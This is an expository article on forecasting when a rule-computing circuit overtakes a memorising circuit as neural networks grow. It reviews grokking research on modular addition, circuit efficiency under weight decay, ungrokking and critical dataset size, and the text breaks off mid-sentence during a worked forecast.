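# Predicting the model size at which one circuit overtakes another

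## Two circuits for one task, and what overtaking means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, called parameters. Training changes these weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. It doesn't fix how the network gets from input to output, and for many tasks more than one method fits the examples. A circuit is an internal mechanism that carries out one such method from start to finish. A single network can hold two circuits for the same task, with its output a blend of the two. The blend can change with model size. A small model may get its answers mostly from one circuit, while a larger model trained on the same data in the same way gets them mostly from the other. The crossover size is the size at which the second circuit begins to contribute more than the first. Researchers don't yet know whether measurements on small models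 can predict it.

Researchers want to predict the model size at which one circuit overtakes another because they mostly study circuits in small models, where the work is feasible, and hope the findings hold in large ones. If a different circuit takes over at a size in between, a finding about the small model, including one about its safety, may not describe the large model.

### Addition modulo 113

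Much of the research uses one small task: adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The experimenter trains the network on some of them and keeps the rest for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 follows 4.

For every sum the network produces 113 raw scores, one for each possible answer. These scores are logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct answer receives, averaged over the training examples. The loss therefore keeps falling as the correct logit pulls further ahead of the others, even after every training answer is right. The usual way to get larger logits is to have larger weights, and many training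 recipes include a penalty against exactly that. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training minimises as

total loss = loss on the examples + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²

The parameter norm is the overall size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. The second term is weight decay, and α sets its strength. The loss on the examples pushes the norm up, weight decay pushes it down, and training settles where the two balance.

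A network can solve the training sums by storing them as a table. That is a memorising circuit, and it is useless for any sum outside the table. A generalising circuit computes the rule and so works on sums that the network has never seen. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what the rule-computing circuit looks like inside a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Theirs had a single layer, and they trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 sums. The algorithm that they recovered uses waves:

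1. The network turns each input number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency. Adding 113 to a leads back to the same point, so the "subtract 113" part of the rule takes care of itself.
2. The middle of the network combines the two inputs with the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). In effect it adds two angles.
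3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c.
4. The network adds these values up over several frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

The last step matters because a single frequency separates the answers badly. With one wave, the correct answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so only the correct answer scores highest in the sum. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of those five waves accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. As a stronger test, they removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, while removing everything except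 the five lowered it by 70%.

This is called the Fourier circuit, after the mathematics of breaking a signal into waves. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks in the original work used anywhere from three to eight frequencies, and later researchers found that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different circuit. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the Fourier circuit's trigonometric addition in an image generator that does the sums with pictures. It is safest to treat "the generalising circuit" as the name of a family, as Varma and colleagues do. Its members compute the same rule, and the random starting weights partly determine which one a given run learns.

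### Grokking

The two circuits attracted attention because of a strange training curve. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer of about 400,000 parameters on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training equations was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They named this late generalisation grokking.

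Grokking was typical near the smallest training set from which the network could generalise. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose closer together. On another task, composing permutations of five objects, each 1% cut in training data lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50% when the network trained on roughly a quarter of the table. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training data but did not generalise within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

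Judged by performance on unseen sums, grokking looks like a long stall and then a jump. Nanda and colleagues could track the circuits behind it because they knew which frequencies to look for. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only the five key frequencies left in its output, and how badly it did on the training sums with those frequencies removed. The network memorised for about the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). The Fourier circuit then grew steadily until epoch 9,400, while the loss on unseen sums stayed flat. Performance on unseen sums jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorising circuit. Accuracy on new inputs is therefore a late signal of the balance between circuits, in this case by thousands of epochs.

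Varma and colleagues argue that the generalising circuit wins in the end because, with enough training data, it is the more efficient of the two. It produces larger logits for the same parameter norm, so weight decay favours it. This doesn't explain the million-step run of Power and colleagues, which had no weight decay. (Nanda and colleagues, however, could not get their networks to grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.) Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suspect that ordinary gradient descent also favours the more efficient circuit, but more weakly. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but in a somewhat non-standard set-up and in a milder form than in arithmetic.

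### Three meanings of "overtake"

In a run that groks, the network learns the memorising circuit first, but the generalising circuit is stronger once training has converged, meaning that further training no longer changes much. Which circuit won therefore depends on when we look and what we measure. The same is true of which circuit wins as models grow. The literature contains at least three versions of that question, and their answers differ even on the direction of the change.

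One version asks which circuit is stronger at convergence. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, trained one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113. A model of width 64 reached near-perfect accuracy on unseen sums from 3,000 training examples; a model of width 32 needed 4,000. Hold the training set at 3,000, then, and growth hands the task to the generalising circuit. (They inferred the circuit from accuracy on unseen sums and did not look for the waves themselves. At convergence that is a reasonable shortcut.)

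A different version of the question is which circuit the network learns first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on division modulo various primes and found that the smaller models that could learn the task generalised without delay. Past a certain size, models memorised first and generalised afterwards. Growth favours the memorising circuit here because larger models learned both circuits faster, but the speed-up was greater for memorising. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result from Huang and colleagues, because a large model can memorise first and still end up with the rule.

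The remaining version of overtaking concerns which circuit dominates after a given amount of training, before training is complete. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied in-context learning, where a model has to infer the task from its input sequence. A memorising solution assumes that the task is one of those in the training mixture, while a generalising solution allows for any task of the same general kind. With a moderate number of tasks in the mixture, the transformers behaved like the generalising solution early in training and like the memorising one later, which is the reverse of grokking. Wider models behaved like the memorising solution under more of the conditions tested. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the models' outputs with those of two ideal predictors but did not examine the weights, so the circuits behind the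 outputs are an inference.

An invented example shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose someone trains five models on the same data and measures, in each model, how long each circuit takes to learn and what share of the correct answer's logit comes from the generalising circuit.

| Parameters | Epochs to learn the memorising circuit | Epochs to learn the generalising circuit | Generalising share after 1,000 epochs | Generalising share at convergence |
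|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 900 | 400 | 80% | 20% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 250 | 70% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 120 | 200 | 65% | 40% |
| 300,000 | 60 | 150 | 55% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 120 | 30% | 85% |

Interpolation between the rows, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives three crossover sizes for the same pair of circuits. As size increases, the memorising circuit becomes the one learned first at about 41,000 parameters, the generalising circuit becomes the stronger one at convergence at about 170,000, and the preference after 1,000 epochs switches to the memorising circuit at about 380,000. The largest of these sizes is nearly ten times the smallest, and two of the switches favour the memorising circuit while the other favours the generalising one. An experimenter training the million-parameter model would therefore name the memorising circuit as the winner after 1,000 epochs but the generalising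 circuit at convergence. The choice of 1,000 epochs is also arbitrary. Each training budget has its own crossover size, and as the budget grows, the entries in the fourth column of the table must eventually match those in the fifth.

### The forecasting problem

Suppose the task, the training data and the training recipe are fixed, and let g(P) be the lead of the generalising circuit over the memorising one in a model of size P. Depending on what "overtake" means, g(P) could be, for example, the generalising circuit's share of the logit minus one half, or the logarithm of the ratio of the two learning times. The crossover size P* is the size at which g(P*) = 0. A forecaster has measurements of g at sizes P₁ < P₂ < … < Pₙ, ideally repeated over several random seeds, all below the size of the target, the large model that the forecaster cares about. The forecaster must estimate P* and give an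 interval that contains it with a stated probability, but may also answer that there is no crossing below the target.

If g changes sign somewhere among the measured sizes, a few more training runs will locate the crossing precisely. Prediction is harder when the same circuit leads at every measured size, because the forecaster has to extend the curve. If only the three smallest models in the table existed, the last column would give shares of 20%, 30% and 40%. A straight line through them, again with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches 50% at about 310,000 parameters. The invented curve steepens and crosses at about 170,000, but the steepening can't be seen in the first three rows. A realistic interval has to allow for the scatter between seeds and for the chance that the curve has some other shape, which is much harder to quantify.

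In 2023 Nanda and colleagues wrote that the field had no general way to predict when such a transition would come. Song and Ye ask whether the parameter count at which grokking begins can be predicted. They also give an extrapolated forecast with an interval, which is rare. From learning times for ten primes between 97 and 139, they calculated that no model of any size would grok consistently beyond a modulus of about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. This is a forecast of a modulus, not yet of a crossover size. The interval comes from resampling the ten primes while holding the form of the fitted curves fixed, so it covers measurement noise but not the possibility that the form is wrong.

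## Measuring circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Forecasting which circuit will be stronger at convergence requires a measurable property of each circuit that determines the outcome. When training includes weight decay, the main candidate is circuit efficiency. Varma and colleagues defined it, measured it, and used it to predict two behaviours that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. Their networks were all one-layer transformers of width 128. They varied the amount of training data but not the model size, so their results show how the circuits' relative strength changes as the dataset grows. Forecasting the crossover size requires the same measurements across models of different sizes.

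### What efficiency means

Weight decay can select between solutions that fit the training data equally well. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example. Training starts from w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, and within about ten steps it reaches a good fit near (0, 2), which would give 3 + 4 = 8. Weight decay alone then moves the weights along the line of good fits over a few hundred steps, towards the smallest norm, which is close to (1, 1), or ordinary addition.

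In a transformer the competing solutions are circuits, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. Varma and colleagues measure efficiency by scaling the circuits until they produce the same average logit, then comparing their parameter norms. The circuit with the smaller norm is more efficient. Dividing logits by norm would be simpler, but that ratio changes with the circuit's scale. If doubling all of a circuit's weights quadruples its logits, the ratio doubles, even though the circuit works the same way as before.

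Grokking, on this account, needs three ingredients:

1. The task has both a memorising and a generalising circuit that do well on the training data.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

Generalisation is delayed because the network learns the generalising circuit slowly. In one run that Varma and colleagues tracked, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm was at its peak. By about step 1,500, the generalising circuit contributed more to the correct logit than the memorising one. The loss on unseen sums began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

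### Why memorising gets costlier with more data

Suppose a network trains on D examples, and then a fresh copy trains on the same examples plus one more. On average the second solution can't be more efficient. If it were, it would also have been the better solution for the original D examples, and training should have found it there. Efficiency stays level for a generalising circuit, which already gets the new example right, but falls for a memorising circuit, which needs extra norm to store it.

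So the norm that memorising needs should rise with every example, while the norm that generalising needs should stay flat. With a handful of examples, fewer than five, say, memorising is surely cheaper. The critical dataset size is where the two costs meet. For some tasks they may not meet at all, because the complete table of inputs is too small to make memorising expensive. (This could be why the networks of Power and colleagues never generalised on x³ + xy² + y, though nobody seems to have checked.)

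The argument assumes that training finds the best available solution for each dataset, but training often fails to do so near the threshold.

### Two lookup tables and an exponent

To see whether the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a toy model out of two fixed lookup tables. Both give the right answers on the training examples. On test examples the generalising table is right and the memorising table is confidently wrong. The model's logits are

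w_G × (generalising table) + w_M × (memorising table)

and training adjusts only the two weights. Each table has a base norm, P_G or P_M, which is its cost at weight 1. At weight w the cost is w^(1/κ) × P. The exponent κ (kappa) describes how quickly outputs grow when parameters grow. In a plain network with κ layers and no bias terms, doubling every parameter multiplies the output by 2^κ, and the formula copies that behaviour.

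Since the tables agree on the training examples, the loss on those examples depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. Moving weight from one table to the other leaves the fit unchanged, so the weight decay term alone determines the split. That term is

α/2 × (w_G^(2/κ) × P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) × P_M²)

If κ is below 2, each further unit of weight on a table costs more than the last, and the cheapest arrangement uses both tables. Setting the two marginal costs equal gives

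w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

If κ is 2 or more, each further unit costs no more than the last. The more efficient table then gets all the weight.

The simulations used κ = 1.2, so the exponent in the ratio is 3. With P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, the generalising table ends up with eight times the weight of the memorising one, or 89% of the total.

The value of κ strongly affects how early a forecaster can predict the crossing. If two circuits are nearly matched, with the memorising one needing 10% more norm, the generalising circuit gets 57% of the weight at κ = 1.2 and 97% at κ = 1.9. A forecaster who tracks the shares in small models would therefore see the crossing well in advance at κ = 1.2, but would get very little warning at κ = 1.9. With κ at 2 or above there would be no warning, because the share would jump from 0 to 100%.

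The speed of learning needed a separate device. Each weight in the toy model is a product of two smaller weights, and the gradient on one is proportional to the size of the other. Starting one of the pair at 0.005 instead of 1 makes the whole product grow slowly. Varma and colleagues then removed the ingredients one at a time:

| P_G | P_M | Learning of the generalising table | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
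| 1 | 2 | Slow | Falls long after the training loss (grokking) |
| 4 | 2 | Slow | Stays high |
| 1 | 2 | As fast as the memorising table | Falls with the training loss |

They present this as a check that the ingredients suffice, and warn against reading it as a quantitative model of real networks.

### Measuring each circuit by itself

When a network contains both circuits, it is not obvious how to divide the parameter norm between them. Varma and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks that contained only one of the circuits.

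To measure the memorising circuit, they gave every training sum a random answer. This left no rule to find, so they could attribute the whole norm at convergence to memorising.

For the generalising circuit, Varma and colleagues trained networks on large datasets and kept those whose logits closely matched what a Fourier circuit could produce. They treated the logits for every pair of inputs and every candidate answer, 113 × 113 × 113 or about 1.44 million numbers, as one long vector. A Fourier circuit with a single frequency would produce the pattern cos(w(a+b−c)), and the 56 possible frequencies give 56 distinct patterns, which together span what the researchers call the trigonometric subspace. Projecting the logit vector onto this subspace shows how much of the network's output the Fourier circuit can account for. They accepted a network as generalising-only if more than 95% of the logit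 norm lay in the subspace.

For each training run, Varma and colleagues recorded the size of the correct logit, the parameter norm and the number of training examples. They varied the strength of weight decay to get different norms, and repeated runs with different random seeds. They sorted the runs into six bands by logit size and plotted the norm against the number of examples within each band. As predicted, the generalising curves are flat, while the memorising curves rise because memorising a larger training set requires a larger norm to produce the same logits.

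Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for the flat curve in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained a small network without attention on addition modulo 59 and recorded its norm when it grokked. The norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether they trained on 30% of the table or 65%. This measure is rougher because they didn't hold the logits fixed and the norm is for the whole network.

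The averages hide a large spread between seeds. In the pooled data for generalising networks, larger norms don't appear to go with larger logits. The relationship shows up only among runs that share a seed and a dataset size. Varma and colleagues suspect that runs differ because some sets of Fourier frequencies are more efficient than others. The memorising networks varied even more, and the most efficient of them were more efficient than the generalising ones. The two efficiencies at a given dataset size therefore vary from run to run.

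The random-label method also assumes that a network stores random answers the same way it would store real ones. In real sums, a + b and b + a have the same answer, so one stored entry can serve for both. Random labels lack this symmetry, so Huang and colleagues gave both orders the same random label in their own memorisation experiments. The difference is probably small near the threshold, because with 1,500 of the 12,769 pairs in the training set, only about one example in eight also appears in reverse order.

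For networks that contain both circuits, Varma and colleagues used the trigonometric part of the logits to represent the generalising circuit and the remainder to represent the memorising circuit. They note that both circuits raise the correct answer's logit on training examples, so the trigonometric part tends to include some of the memorising circuit's output. They also note that the measure uses only the correct logit, whereas the loss depends on how far that logit is above the others. These flaws matter for forecasting because networks near a crossing are expected to contain both circuits.

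### Ungrokking

Training fresh networks on less and less data until they stop generalising is a very slow way to find the critical dataset size. The time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and Varma and colleagues put the threshold well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had shown grokking. A network that hasn't generalised may only need more training time.

Their alternative starts from the other side:

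1. Train a network on all 12,769 sums until it has fully generalised.
2. Continue training it on a small subset.
3. Measure its accuracy at convergence on the sums outside the subset.
4. Repeat with subsets of different sizes, and find where that accuracy collapses.

If the subset is below the critical size, memorising it takes less parameter norm than keeping the rule, so weight decay should shift norm back to the memorising circuit. The experiment used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 examples, with ten seeds at each. As predicted, networks on the smallest subsets went from perfect accuracy on the other sums to almost none, while their training accuracy stayed at 100%. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking, and they also found it in nine other tasks drawn from modular arithmetic and permutation groups.

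Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is a special case in which the network sees nothing new and only loses some of its old examples. According to the efficiency account, it sets in sharply below a particular dataset size. A fall in test accuracy isn't enough to show ungrokking. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained without weight decay that generalise and later lose the ability, with no change in the training data. With a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy stayed at its peak. An ungrokking experiment therefore needs weight decay, and ideally a control run that continues on the full dataset.

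In these networks the handover between circuits was gradual. As the subset grew, the ratio of the generalising circuit's correct logit to the memorising circuit's rose steadily, across six orders of magnitude. Test accuracy also changed smoothly, but much of its change fell within a narrow range of that ratio. In the toy model, mixtures of this sort occur only when κ is below 2. That is encouraging for prediction, because it suggests that the logits carry information about a crossing before accuracy does. (The ratio does inherit the flaws of the residual measure.)

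### The effect of weight decay

Although weight decay drives the whole process, its strength, α, doesn't appear in the toy model's formula for w_G / w_M, because α multiplies the penalty on both tables equally. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical dataset size would not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there was some. When they repeated the ungrokking experiment at several strengths, the curves of accuracy against subset size nearly coincided. The same was true in most of the nine other tasks.

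Fresh training runs give very different results. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a network of about 12,000 parameters, trained on 80% of the addition table modulo 10, grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% at a weight decay of 0.1, and in none at 1.0. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on addition modulo 31 all grokked at any non-zero weight decay up to 0.003. None grokked within 15,000 epochs without weight decay, and at 0.01 they could no longer fit the training set. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found that nearly all networks grokked within 150,000 steps at a weight decay of 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that the memorising solution is stable below about 1.0, so longer training wouldn't help.

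If Kataria is right, the threshold does depend on the strength of weight decay. But these experiments measure whether a network reaches the generalising circuit within a training budget, and weight decay strongly affects how long that takes. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the average delay in a four-layer network from 220,000 steps to about 25,000. Many of Kataria's networks did grok at 0.1, which fits slow progress better than a stable memorising solution. The efficiency account may not apply to the failures at high strengths, because it assumes that both circuits can fit the training data, and heavy weight decay can make that impossible.

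The independence result helps forecast the balance between circuits at convergence, because forecasters have one fewer setting to match between small and large models. It helps very little in forecasting what a model will do after a fixed amount of training.

### Semi-grokking and the width of the threshold

The theory allows two outcomes for a network trained from scratch at the critical dataset size. The network either ends up using only one circuit or settles on a mixture of the two and gets some of the unseen sums right. Varma and colleagues call the mixed outcome semi-grokking when it occurs long after the network has fitted its training data.

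Semi-grokking was hard to find because a run needs two circuits of almost equal efficiency, efficiency varies by seed, and accuracy is sensitive to small changes in the ratio between the circuits. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks, ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the typical threshold so that a few runs would by chance have an unusually weak generalising circuit or an unusually strong memorising one. At least six runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one that finished with 83% accuracy on unseen sums.

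Many other networks passed through a stage of middling accuracy. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its parameter norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues guess that gradient descent had found a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to learn. They also guess that, with more training, many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully and many of the runs that never generalised would have generalised partially. If so, even tens of millions of epochs don't guarantee convergence near the threshold.

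The two experiments also give different thresholds. A fresh network trained on about 2,000 examples ended with roughly 70% accuracy. Networks that first learned the rule from the full table and then trained on a subset reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds. A likely reason for the gap is that training on the full table produces a better generalising circuit than training on a small dataset does. In support of this, when trained on the same small datasets, networks that started from the generalising circuit always reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights.

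A modest spread in efficiency is enough to make the threshold this wide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that generalising needs a norm of 30 to produce a given logit, and that memorising D examples needs a norm of 0.75 × √D. The two are equal at D = 1,600. If each norm can vary by 10% either way between seeds, a run with the lowest generalising norm and the highest memorising norm crosses at about 1,070 examples, while a run with the highest generalising norm and the lowest memorising norm crosses at about 2,390. The more slowly the memorising norm rises with D, the more a small difference in either norm moves the crossing.

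If the two efficiencies change only slowly as models grow, small errors in measuring them will also produce large errors in the predicted crossover size. A threshold from one seed is therefore nearly useless for predicting that size, and a forecast would need to give a range or a probability. It would also need thresholds that were all measured by the same method. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) uses a similar term, "critical data size", for the point at which fresh networks begin to generalise, which it finds somewhere above 1,500 examples in its modular addition experiments. Huang and colleagues also trained fresh networks, and found semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 examples at every width they tested. Neither result is comparable with an ungrokking threshold, and mixing the two kinds of measurement across model sizes could create a false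 trend or hide a real one.

### Objections to the efficiency account

The most direct problem for Varma and colleagues' explanation is that grokking also occurs without weight decay, which they call its biggest limitation. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours the generalising circuit. If it does, and its effect adds to that of weight decay, then weakening weight decay should slow the transition but need not stop it, which matches experimental results. However, this extension was proposed after the fact, and a forecaster can't use it until someone measures gradient descent's own effect.

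*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) explains the role of weight decay differently. It argues that a network that has fitted its training data can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits, until rounding errors stop it from learning anything more. On this view, weight decay mainly limits this scaling and so prevents the errors. This doesn't contradict the measured curves of norm against data. But both explanations predict that a network will fail to grok without weight decay, so that failure is weak evidence for the efficiency account.

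Truong and colleagues tested the role of the norm by rescaling the weights after every training step, which held the norm at a chosen multiple of the norm at which unconstrained networks grok. The networks grokked at every multiple from 0.85 to 1.15, and the time they took grew exponentially with the norm. A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking. This fits fairly easily with the efficiency account, because even when the total norm is fixed, the loss falls if norm moves to the circuit that produces larger logits from the same norm. However, efficiency alone does not predict how long the delay will be.

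Two further findings reported in the same paper are harder to reconcile with using parameter norm to measure efficiency. In a transformer with normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals to a standard size, the overall weight norm no longer set the scale of the output, and only the norm of the final output weights had a consistent value at grokking. The norm of the whole network may therefore be the wrong measure of circuit efficiency. According to Truong and colleagues, *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) shows that penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights can drive grokking, as weight decay does, and that the ordinary parameter norm often grows while the network generalises.

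Varma and colleagues point out that norm is only one constraint on a network, and that circuits may also compete for space in a narrow layer or interfere with each other's signals. They accept that this may limit how far their theory applies. Both of these other constraints plausibly ease as a network gets wider, so a change in model size could change which circuit prevails for reasons that measuring norm would not reveal.

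The theory may not be precise enough to make quantitative predictions. In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader asked Rohin Shah, one of its two lead authors, to predict quantities such as the critical dataset size in larger models. He declined to give numbers and wrote that the team had already tried to derive quantitative predictions in the settings they studied, but these "fell pretty flat". For κ, for example, they had expected a circuit's logits to follow a power law in its norm, as in the toy model, but nearly all their evidence seemed to contradict this, including the measured curves for the two circuits. He said the measurements might be at fault, perhaps because a network trained on random labels differs from the memorising circuit in a network that groks.

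This is a more serious setback for forecasting than for the explanation of grokking. Varma and colleagues confirmed that one circuit needs a larger parameter norm as the dataset grows while the other doesn't, that accuracy collapses below some dataset size, and that weight decay doesn't change that size. These predictions concern the existence and direction of effects. Forecasting the crossover size requires extending a curve, and the only curve the theory offered has apparently failed even at a single model size.

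### Efficiency at more than one model size

No published study appears to have measured circuit efficiency directly at several model sizes. Song and Ye trained networks of many sizes on random labels, but they recorded how long memorising took, not the norm it needed. Huang and colleagues trained networks of different widths from scratch and looked for the threshold in their final accuracy. This method locates the point where the two circuits balance but doesn't measure the norm each one needs.

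Kataria comes closest. He trained networks of widths 128, 256 and 512 on modular addition and division, and in 14 runs with a clear delay he measured the ratio of the parameter norm at generalisation to the norm at memorisation. The median ratio was 0.42, and the middle half of the runs fell between 0.31 and 0.54. He doesn't break the ratio down by width. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger drop in transformers of width 128. The squared norm at memorisation was between 7.5 and 28.5 times the squared norm after grokking, which corresponds to a norm ratio of about 0.19 to 0.37.

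Ratios like these suggest a difference in efficiency but don't measure it directly. The logits can differ between the two moments, so part of the drop in norm may reflect a change in output rather than in the norm needed to produce a given output. Part of the drop may also come from training removing weights that did nothing useful. This is a possible reason why, in the run that Varma and colleagues followed closely, the norm fell between steps 200 and 1,500 while the logits of both circuits rose.

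The missing experiment would repeat the random-label runs and the generalising-only runs at several widths, then plot the norm needed for a fixed logit against the number of examples to see how both curves move with width. Shah thought his team could do first experiments on larger models within a week, since they already had the code. He expected no major qualitative changes with size, though the critical dataset size might well shift. He thought interpreting the results would be the hard part and could take months or years. In his hypothetical example, the right learning rate might depend on the number of layers, and a trend seen at a constant learning rate might reverse once the experimenter corrected for that.

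## How the critical dataset size changes with model size

A forecaster can avoid measuring the two efficiencies separately by measuring the critical dataset size, at which they are equal. Suppose an experimenter finds it for networks of several sizes and draws a curve, D_crit(P), through the results. Reading the curve backwards gives a forecast: for someone with D training examples, the crossover size P* is the size at which

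D_crit(P*) = D

The forecast depends on whether the critical dataset size rises or falls as models grow, and the two main experiments have produced conflicting results on this. If it falls, networks larger than P* have enough data to favour the generalising circuit, and smaller ones don't. If it rises, the larger networks memorise instead. If it stays level, model size makes no difference and there is no crossover to predict.

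The steepness of the threshold curve also affects how far an error in the curve shifts the predicted crossover size. If D_crit is proportional to P^(−β) with β = 0.2, a curve that is 10% too high makes the predicted crossover size about 60% too high, because 1.1 to the power 1/0.2 is 1.61.

### Thresholds from width 32 to width 64

Huang and colleagues ran the more direct of the two experiments. The number of addition examples needed for near-perfect accuracy fell from 4,000 at width 32 to 3,000 at width 64, and the widths in between followed the same trend. They tested seven widths with training sets of 2,000 to 4,000 examples in steps of 200, using 11 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 847 runs. Every network fitted its training data within a few epochs.

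Huang and colleagues call these figures critical dataset sizes, but each marks the upper end of a transition. At width 64, the transition runs from 2,000 to 3,000 examples. Varma and colleagues use the term for the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, which should lie within that range.

Without measurements of efficiency, the falling threshold has at least two possible explanations. Greater width may make the generalising circuit relatively more efficient, which is how Huang and colleagues interpret it. Wide networks may also just learn faster, as they did for Song and Ye. With a fixed training budget, a wide network could then generalise on a small dataset before training ends while a narrow one does not, even if both would eventually learn the same circuit. This is a serious possibility because networks near the threshold can take millions of epochs to generalise.

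### Four regimes and double descent

Memorisation capacity, the amount of data a network can memorise, limits where the curve for critical dataset size applies. To measure it, Huang and colleagues assigned random answers to all 12,769 sums and recorded the share that networks of different widths could learn. Capacity rose with width and hardly varied between seeds. Since capacity rises with model size while the critical dataset size falls, the two curves cross and divide the combinations of model size and dataset size into four regimes.

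| Regime | Size of the training set | Course of training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | Above capacity | The network memorises part of the data, then begins to generalise, which raises accuracy on training and unseen sums together | Width 8, 3,000 examples |
| Ungrokking | Below capacity and below the critical size | The network memorises everything and doesn't generalise | Width 32, 2,600 examples |
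| Semi-grokking | Near the critical size | The network memorises everything, then gets some unseen sums right | Width 32, 3,000 examples |
| Grokking | Above the critical size but within capacity | The network memorises everything, then generalises almost perfectly | Width 64, 3,000 examples |

(Here "ungrokking" means that a fresh network never learns the rule, not that a network loses it.)

Progression and grokking both end in generalisation, but for different reasons. In progression, a network of width 8 has no room to store 3,000 sums, so it can lower its training loss further only by learning part of the rule, and its parameter norm rises as it does so. In grokking, a network of width 64 has already fitted its data and moves to the rule because the rule needs a smaller parameter norm, so its norm falls. Progression is also erratic, and Huang and colleagues saw it clearly in only some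 of their seeds.

The regimes explain a pattern called double descent, in which error on unseen examples falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. With 2,600 examples, accuracy on unseen sums first rose with width. It then dropped to zero between widths 24 and 40, where networks were large enough to memorise all the examples, and recovered in wider networks. With 3,000 examples, the drop was smaller and occurred between widths 28 and 36. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy rose steadily with width.

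Huang and colleagues also predicted from the diagram that a harder rule would raise the critical dataset size without changing the memorisation capacity, so double descent would appear at dataset sizes where plain addition shows little of it. They tested this with (a + b)² modulo 113 and 3,000 examples, and the networks of width 24 now got none of the unseen sums right. Davies, Langosco and Krueger had already proposed, in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2022), that the two phenomena share one dynamic, which also operates as model capacity varies.

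One dataset can therefore have two crossover sizes. With 2,600 examples, a network stops partially generalising as it grows, then starts again at a larger size. Networks of widths 4 to 20 can't memorise the data, so testing only those widths would reveal little about which circuit is more efficient in a network that can. Small models are useful for this forecast only if they are large enough to hold the memorising circuit.

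### A trial forecast for 2,600 examples

Huang and colleagues don't extrapolate their thresholds, but we can use their two end points to estimate the width at which 2,600 examples should be enough. The thresholds are 4,000 examples at width 32 and 3,000 at width 64.

If the threshold falls linearly with width, it drops by 31.25 examples per unit. After width 64 it has to drop another 400, which takes 12.8 units, so it reaches 2,600 near width 77. If it follows a power law instead, it falls by a quarter each time the width doubles and reaches 2,600 near width 90.

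Huang and colleagues did train networks on 2,600 examples up to width 100, and report that full grokking did not occur in that range. Both forecasts are too low. The obvious suspect is the shape of the curve, since many other curves pass through the same two points:

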